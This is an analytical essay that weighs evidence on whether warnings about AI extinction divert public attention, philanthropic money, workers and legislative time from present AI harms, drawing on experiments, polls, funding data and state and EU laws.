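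| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could have expected three or four false alarms at that threshold if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-values are higher than the original ones to allow for this.

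The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently lower any rating of immediate risks, and in the first study they raised one. Participants still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

The drop of 0.42 in the second study is the best evidence for the distraction argument, though its adjusted p-value is just above the usual threshold for significance. The third study did not reproduce the drop, but the studies differed. Half of the second study's participants were British, and everyone in that study rated a random selection of the statements, whereas participants in the third rated all of them. The drop may have been a fluke, or British readers may react differently.

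The experiments are strong evidence against a large distraction effect from reading headlines, but they do not rule out a very small one. For the impact of immediate risks, the third study's figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which gives good grounds for rejecting a drop as large as 0.42 but not a drop of 0.1. A simple average of the second and third studies gives a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi's title is more definite about the absence of distraction, but in their results they write only that they found no "consistent evidence" of it.

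The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, also claims slightly more than the ratings support. Participants thought extinction less likely than bias or job losses, but rated its potential impact about the same. People can worry more about one harm than another even if they think it much less likely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies of 2,147 people in the US and China, found that people think preventing extinction should be a priority and deserves far more resources, even though the median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at only 5 per cent.

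### What headlines can't test

Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, but a person who follows the news may see hundreds of warnings over several years, and the effect could build up or wear off. Studies with longer exposure have looked at whether warnings persuade people, not at whether they reduce concern about other harms. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The audience was hardly typical of the public, since its median estimate was already so high before the event.

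Concern is also easier to increase than time or money. After reading about extinction, a woman may worry more about both extinction and biased algorithms, but if she writes only one letter to her representative that month, she has to choose a subject. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their outcomes, but someone worried about either kind of harm could sign it, so a signature can't show which one that person would put first.

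The largest gap is that the experiments tested members of the public, while critics are often more worried about editors, officials and funders, who decide what everyone else hears about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from other harms, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

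At least one prominent critic, Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind about the distraction argument, both for individual opinion and for the coalitions that influence policy, which he treated as separate questions. Narayanan, a computer scientist known for the *AI Snake Oil* project, praised Hoes and Gilardi's paper and said he had been wrong, though he had reached that conclusion more than a year earlier. He thought that in practice the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other.

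### Searches, followers and news coverage

Data on what people searched for and read can give some evidence about attention outside experiments. At the end of 2023, an AI governance specialist who felt closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp checked whether that year's surge in extinction talk had drawn attention from present harms. The analysis used five indicators: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to AI ethics organisations, and the history of environmentalism. The analysis is now three years old, and policies and grants in particular have had time to change.

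Searches for most present harms rose after the surge began, compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge. The analyst measured the changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much interest in a topic normally varies. Interest in copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations, in AI ethics by 1.0 and in algorithmic bias by 0.5. Interest in lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

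However, interest in AI generally was growing, which could have hidden a distraction effect. The analyst therefore fitted a model in which searches for a harm depend on interest in extinction, interest in AI generally, and other causes unrelated to either. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction was associated with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright (95 per cent interval, 0.10 to 0.44) and an equally large rise in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The analyst named copyright as the only harm that might have lost attention, although the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly below zero.

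These estimates are weak evidence, as the analyst admitted. If novelists sued an AI company in a month with little talk of extinction, searches for copyright would jump while searches for extinction were low. In the model's estimates, this would make extinction talk appear to suppress interest in copyright, even though the lawsuit caused the jump.

AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the surge as before it. Meredith Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender both had sudden increases, but they were also well-known critics of talk of extinction, so some of their new followers may have been interested in that dispute rather than in their work on present harms.

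The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Climate change may have drawn attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet richer countries still reduced their exposure to polluted air. The analyst finally doubted that the whole question was important, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little to argue about.

Newer studies don't suggest that present harms have disappeared from the news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage shifted sharply towards warnings after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" without specifying any. But *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the media concentrate on tangible social harms, such as economic and environmental damage, malicious use and misinformation. *Global Perspectives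 of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp increase in the total amount of coverage, so warnings of extinction need not have displaced reporting on present harms. None of these studies can show what editors would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Search data up to September 2025 also suggest that two years of prominent extinction warnings had not stopped people from noticing a present harm. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the statement on extinction risk came out, and remained low afterwards. In August 2025, news about a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to far more searches, and search interest in "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

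### Whether extinction moves people to act

That comparison comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), but their own complaint is that extinction warnings mostly fail to move the public at all. The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, want strong policies against catastrophic risk. They argue that campaigners will get them sooner by talking about jobs and children.

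Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. These findings come from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge that nobody has directly shown the same effects in messages about AI. Yet *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. They explain this by arguing that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War had made nuclear war easy to imagine. That is plausible, but if reminders of death reliably put people off, the film should have failed anyway.

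Their main new evidence is a poll of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the respondent chose the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

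This method ranks messages well but measures their effect poorly. Respondents have to pick a strongest and a weakest message even if all four would persuade them to sign a petition, or none would, and the study didn't test whether anyone actually signed one. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message can greatly lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

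A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, addresses some of these problems. The organisation's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between people's worry about AI and their willingness to act, and set out a plan to measure real actions as well as intentions. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the March 2026 results. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

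Extinction thus ranked last in two polls that used different methods in different countries. Their results are less consistent on which theme to emphasise instead. Jobs ranked first in the American poll but well behind environmental harms in the British one, and the American poll did not include an environmental theme.

Evidence about trends in public opinion is less clear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, report that this concern held steady at around 60 per cent. Whatever the earlier trend was, the autumn 2026 *Politico* poll suggests that most Americans still take the danger seriously.

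Until recently, campaigners had not tried very hard to reach the public either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that advocates have only now turned to social media videos. Extinction protests may therefore be small because of a lack of organising as well as an unappealing message. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the 300 or so people at PauseAI's London march in February 2026 with a petition of over 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes less effort than joining a march, and the residents had a particular building to stop.

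### Advice for people whom extinction did persuade

Trippenbach and colleagues expect their conclusion to surprise the AI safety community, whose members were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and suggest that such people are unusual. Selection would explain why members find this hard to see. People who were unmoved by the warning never joined, so a campaigner who tests a slogan on colleagues is testing it on people it has already persuaded. Transformer mentions a survey that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts to name the community's biggest mistakes, and "overly theoretical argumentation" was among the most common answers.

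Belonging could also lead members to keep using the message after the evidence has turned against it. A member who opens a speech with jobs may seem half-hearted to friends who think everyone could die. Nobody appears to have tested this, and members may instead keep using the message simply because people generally give the reason they find most important.

Extinction can be a useful message for some purposes even if it scores poorly on average. A warning that persuades one person in 1,000 to change career and leaves the rest unmoved would do very badly in a poll of 1,063 people. In a country with 200 million adults, it would still produce 200,000 recruits, many times the field's present workforce. Groups that want researchers or committed activists can reasonably keep talking about extinction, while groups that want millions of voters should probably start with a different message.

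They might also tell more vivid stories. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that such stories can be effective, especially when they are about particular people. A story about one family during an AI takeover might do better than a sentence about the end of the species. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style, which suggests the improvement would be modest.

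If people whose real worry is extinction start with nearer harms without disclosing that worry, they risk another "bait and switch". They also need public anger about chatbots or jobs to produce rules that help with catastrophe, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. According to *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, this strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The full paper is more cautious and warns that campaigns could stall at parental controls or content warnings that calm people down but change nothing else.

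Some campaigners have avoided choosing between extinction and other harms by marching together. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that PauseAI organised the London march with other groups, including Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms, and that the two groups turned out in equal numbers. Hoes and Gilardi's results give Pull the Plug little reason to fear that PauseAI's placards will make passers-by care less about surveillance or lost jobs. The reverse effect, in which Pull the Plug's placards reduce concern about extinction, is a separate question.

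## Whether AI risk takes money, people and legislative time from other causes

Even if warnings of extinction do not reduce public concern about other harms, AI risk could take resources from other causes. A foundation can spend each dollar only once, a graduate can take only one full-time job, and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days.

### A smaller share of a larger budget

Suppose a foundation's budget grows from $100 million to $200 million while global health's share falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Funding for global health still rises, from $60 million to $80 million.

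Suppose a foundation becomes interested in AI risk and doubles its budget from $100 million to $200 million, while its spending on health rises from $60 million to $80 million. Whether AI helped or harmed health depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with the money. If they would have doubled the budget anyway and kept health's share at 60 per cent, health would have received $120 million, so the interest in AI cost it $40 million. If they doubled the budget only because AI alarmed them, health would have received $60 million without AI, so it gained $20 million. The accounts look the same in both cases, and the best evidence of what the donors would otherwise have done is usually what they wrote when they made the decision.

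Real figures also show that a cause's share of donations can grow at a different rate from the amount it receives. Moore (2026) estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that more than 70 organisations directing donations by cost-effectiveness moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Global health received about half of the 2025 money. The share for global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, rose from about 20 to 30 per cent, while the amount rose from roughly $240 million to $600 million.

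Outside the two largest organisations, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, the share of funding for catastrophic risks fell from about 30 to 20 per cent. Total funding outside those two grew from $340 million to $490 million, so the amount for catastrophic risks stayed close to $100 million. These numbers are rough, and Moore sorted the money by cause with help from the AI model Claude, but nearly all of the growth in catastrophic-risk funding seems to have come from Coefficient Giving.

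Earlier years are harder to reconstruct. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combines the grant databases of four funders, adjusts for inflation and removes duplicates. It first reported that funders seemed to have begun squeezing global health in 2025 to pay for AI. Readers then pointed out that the GiveWell estimate was about $155 million too low and that perhaps half of Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk spending for the year was missing. The author added better figures and withdrew some of the conclusions.

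One reader calculated from the same data that, from 2022 to 2024, funding fell by 9 per cent for global health, 13 per cent for longtermist causes and 23 per cent for animal welfare. If money had simply moved from global health to AI, longtermist funding should have risen. However, global health was the largest category, so its fall was the largest in dollars.

Work on AI risk may compete most closely with other efforts to prevent catastrophe. After a reader asked whether AI had taken over the longtermist category, a breakdown of Open Philanthropy's spending showed that it was spending more on AI and about as much as before on the rest. Another reader doubted this because ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had shrunk drastically, as had other well-known groups. Those groups may have lost money from funders not included in the breakdown.

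### The cut to GiveWell in 2023

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mostly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. It funds both AI safety and the health charities that GiveWell recommends, so it is where the two would be most likely to compete for money.

| Commitments | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
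|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's recommendations | $350m | about $100m | about $100m | $1bn |
| AI safety, security and field-building | – | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |

(The first row omits Coefficient Giving's own health programmes, and a dash means that its announcements give no comparable figure.)

The fall in funding for GiveWell's recommendations after 2022 is the best-documented case of crowding out. *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2023) announced $300 million over three years and explained the sharp fall in the annual sum. The fund's assets had dropped by about a third since the end of 2021. Its staff had found new health and policy programmes that looked better value than the weakest of GiveWell's recommendations. The growth of good opportunities in catastrophic risk was also one of the reasons they had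 reconsidered how to split the budget. Health spending as a whole would return to roughly its 2021 level, which was lower than they had planned.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive, explained the reasoning more fully the following spring in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). He wrote that staff began a review at the end of 2022 to advise Tuna and Moskovitz on dividing money between the two halves of the portfolio. They concluded that the case for spending on catastrophic risk had grown stronger, and aimed to roughly double that spending over the next few years if they could find good enough grants.

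One of their arguments would have favoured AI even if nobody had become more worried about it. A hypothetical funder scores grants by the good they do per dollar and pays for everything above a threshold of 10. When the shares it holds fall in value, it raises the threshold to 12.

| Invented grants | Score | Cost | Funded at 10? | Funded at 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best health programmes | 20 | $50m | Yes | Yes |
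| Other health programmes | 11 | $100m | Yes | No |
| Best AI projects | 30 | $100m | Yes | Yes |
| Other AI projects | 5 | $50m | No | No |

Health spending falls from $150 million to $50 million while AI spending stays at $100 million, so AI's share of the total rises from 40 to 67 per cent. Health spending falls because so many health grants sit just above the threshold. Berger believed the real portfolio was similar, with health grants clustered near the threshold and catastrophic-risk grants spread far above and below it.

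The argument is sound if the scores are right, but staff have to score AI projects mostly by judgement. People who already find the case for AI risk convincing will tend to score these projects higher, which protects them from cuts when money is short. Community membership could therefore affect the budget even if no one intends to favour a friend.

The other argument concerned the fraud and collapse at FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy had expected his Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to catastrophic-risk work, a forecast Berger calls very wrong in hindsight. The collapse more than halved the money Open Philanthropy expected the field to have. Its staff assumed by default that returns are logarithmic, which means that halving a field's funding doubles the good done by the next dollar. The collapse therefore gave Open Philanthropy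 a reason to move money towards AI and so, indirectly, away from malaria.

Berger and Oehlsen cite GiveWell's estimate that its top charities prevent a death for around $5,000. The 2022 grant was $250 million more than a year's funding at the new rate, and at that price the difference would prevent about 50,000 deaths. AI can't explain all of the cut, because falling share prices and the new health programmes explain part of it. The 2022 grant was also unusually large, and GiveWell was spending it slowly because it expected less to follow. But AI probably explains some of the cut, because the funder listed catastrophic risk among its reasons.

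Other donors did not make up the difference as fast as Open Philanthropy had thought likely. In April 2023 GiveWell's median projection was to raise $421 million from them in 2024, but it raised $307 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). By then the funder's staff had also changed how they converted GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates into their own, which made its recommendations look 44 per cent better. In 2023 they had guessed that GiveWell's weakest grants might fall up to 30 per cent short of their threshold. A 44 per cent correction would have removed that gap, so some of the cut may have rested on a mistake in comparing health programmes with each other.

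The review also delayed a programme on public health rules, including those on lead poisoning. About half of the children in low- and middle-income countries have blood lead levels at which the World Health Organization recommends action. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy was about to advertise for someone to run the programme, but it waited because nobody knew how much money the review would leave for health. Work on lead received its own budget six months later. Berger counts this among several delays the organisation should have avoided.

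### The surge of 2026

Three years later, funding for both causes rose steeply. In July 2026 the funder raised that year's commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, which nearly doubled its total commitments from the previous decade. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its total grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion, up from $418 million in 2025. AI safety's budget grew about as steeply. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the AI teams committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

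The belief that AI could become very powerful, which made AI safety look urgent, also gave Coefficient Giving a reason to spend more on global health soon. Its main reason, in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), is that its staff expect much more philanthropic money in the coming years and want charities to be ready for it. But they add that very powerful AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so rich that far fewer people would need aid. Anyone who believes this and has a fixed sum for global health should spend it soon.

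Much of the expected money also comes from AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the AI boom seems likely to drive a surge of new philanthropy. Moore mentions that Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged a tenth of his income through Giving What We Can, and that many of the newly wealthy were involved in effective giving before they had much to give. If they donate as Moore hopes, money from the industry that the AI safety community fears will pay for some children's vaccines. But the money may not come, since Coefficient Giving warns that it depends on extremely volatile assets. The funder also calls the $1 billion a one-off.

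Health might still have received even more if less money had gone to AI safety. Since lowering its funding threshold in July, Coefficient Giving has been willing to pay up to about $100 for an extra year of healthy life. At that price, its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, would buy about 1.6 million healthy years. Berger, whose letter celebrates growth in nearly every fund, concedes that "we still face some zero-sum budget decisions".

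It is doubtful that the Resolution money would otherwise have gone to health. In December 2025 the staff expected practical limits to stop GiveWell from spending even $175 million of their money within the year. The funder says its AI work is limited mainly by staff time. If both causes have more money than they can quickly spend, a dollar for one takes little from the other, at least for now. Competition for money would matter much more if the markets fell again, as they did in 2022.

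The effect on global health as a whole is smaller than the effect on this one budget, because the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and many others also fund health on a large scale. As Transformer points out, effective altruists supply only a small part of the effort in global health and animal welfare, but they dominate AI safety. A health ministry might therefore barely notice a decision that doubles AI safety's income, but a charity that relies on GiveWell certainly would.

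### Where the new AI safety workers came from

The number of full-time AI safety workers rose by about 700 between 2022 and 2025, and training grew too. According to Berger's letter, Open Philanthropy first gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became MATS, which ran its first group with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes several groups a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80 per cent of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours also decided to concentrate on AI.

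Many effective altruists say that they cared most about global poverty when they joined and now put the long-term future first, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they left jobs in global poverty or stopped giving to it. For example, a computer science student might give a little money to malaria charities and later become an AI safety researcher. The charities never employed her, and she may still donate. If she hadn't gone into AI safety, she would probably be writing software for a bank.

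The careers that appear in public accounts mostly fit this pattern. Neel Nanda nearly went into finance. Berger mentions that his wife joined MATS as a research manager after a decade as a data scientist at Uber. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million to start an institute to encourage other leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. None of them left a charity for the poor. But they are prominent people whom funders like to mention, and nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the 700 what they would have done otherwise.

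The AI industry is the main competitor for technical researchers. Berger writes that some of the people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company and think it would do about as much good. There is now also money to attract people away from the industry. A new programme called Project Tailwind is looking for founders of ambitious safety projects, and Coefficient Giving thinks that many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting such a project.

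AI risk is more likely to compete with other causes for people without specialised skills. A malaria charity needs a good manager as much as an AI safety group does, but it has little use for an expert on neural networks. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism's leaders which skills the movement would most need over the next five years. Leadership and strategy scored highest, averaging 6.8 out of 7, and management and media experience also scored well. Many technical skills scored lower.

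Coefficient Giving is looking for such people for both causes. It is seeking founders for AI safety through Project Tailwind, and its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announces a scheme for people who will each take charge of one neglected health problem, with up to $50 million or more to start. Someone who could do either job can take only one, and Coefficient Giving says it has more promising AI safety projects than people to work on them.

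The leaders' answers also suggest how much a cause loses when a good candidate goes elsewhere. They were asked how much money would compensate their organisation for hiring its second choice instead of its first, and how much for leaving the post unfilled.

| Average compensation | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| For hiring the second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| For leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

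If an AI safety group hires a charity's favourite candidate for a senior post, the charity loses about a third as much when it has an acceptable second choice as when it has none. The respondents found these questions difficult, and most of them ran organisations that build the movement, not health charities. Even so, a count of people who moved to AI would overstate the damage to the causes they left, because other people can often take their places.

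Of all the survey's statements about AI, the leaders agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people from outside effective altruism. They also wanted the best universities to have separate student groups for the two. A separate AI safety group can recruit students who would never have considered a career in global health. But it may also be the only group that a student with no fixed plans joins, in which case global health loses a possible recruit.

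### State laws on the most powerful models

Legislators heard about AI's present harms before they heard about catastrophic risks. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, observe that the AI ethics movement was unusually successful for a new field at getting governments' attention, and that official AI strategies very often contain long sections on ethics. The question is whether bills about catastrophe later displaced bills about children, workers or discrimination.

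California is a good place to look because its legislature considered many bills of both kinds. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass casualties and other catastrophic damage. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on poverty and corporate power. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill.

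Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In his veto message, he complained that the bill singled out the biggest models and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Many people concerned with present harms would recognise that objection. He also announced that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI within a month, on subjects such as sexual deepfakes, election deception and copies of performers' voices. The long fight over SB 1047 evidently hadn't stopped the legislature from passing them.

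In 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In the following weeks, Newsom also signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to respond properly to users who talk of suicide. But he vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, sponsored by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and the union-backed "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have limited employers' use of automated decisions.

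Those two vetoes are limited evidence that the law about catastrophe crowded out two of the most ambitious bills about present harms. Both bills had already passed the legislature, so they hadn't run out of legislative time, and Newsom's stated objection was that they were too broad. Approving one prominent AI law may have made him feel free to disappoint the supporters of others. But SB 53 had failed once in a stronger form and passed after Wiener had removed much of what companies disliked, which is a simpler explanation for its success.

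New York followed a similar course. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes, also makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Earlier that year, the state had adopted rules on how AI companions respond to suicidal users. The RAISE Act's sponsor in the state senate, Andrew Gounardes, had previously sponsored a law against addictive social media feeds for children. His concern about powerful models, at least, seems to have grown out of his work on present harms rather than replacing it.

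The youth organisation Encode combines the two concerns. It began in 2020 by opposing a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, which critics expected to discriminate against Black defendants. It later sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode's staff must still divide their time between bills, so the competition for time that critics fear could happen inside an alliance as easily as between rival groups.

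### Alliances in Washington and a trade in Brussels

A common threat brought the groups closer together. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, which endangered rules on deepfakes and hiring software as much as SB 53. Children's advocates, unions, musicians, state attorneys general and AI safety groups all objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Concern about extinction alone would probably not have won such a vote, so the safety groups benefited from allies with more familiar worries, who in turn gained some extra lobbyists.

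Opponents of state AI laws can try to divide the groups that support them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, but told them to spare state laws that protect children. A children's group might reasonably accept that bargain, which would leave SB 53 with fewer defenders. Safety groups could be tempted by the opposite bargain, in which Congress passes strong rules on catastrophic risk and overrides state laws on discrimination. That would be a clear case of one concern displacing another, documented in the text of the bill.

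The European Union's Digital Omnibus of 2026 comes closest to such a trade. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes software for hiring, lending and school admissions. People worried about discrimination had wanted these rules most. The European Commission's original proposal left in place the safety duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. The law also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people.

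The Commission said it delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards companies needed to comply with them were late and because it wanted to reduce the burden on business. Those reasons offer an alternative to the crowding-out reading, on which rules about discrimination had to wait while rules about catastrophe stayed on schedule. In July 2025, large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the general-purpose rules. If they had got everything they asked for, people worried about extinction would have lost too. The nudification ban also shows that a present harm could still get into the law when it was concrete enough and had few defenders.
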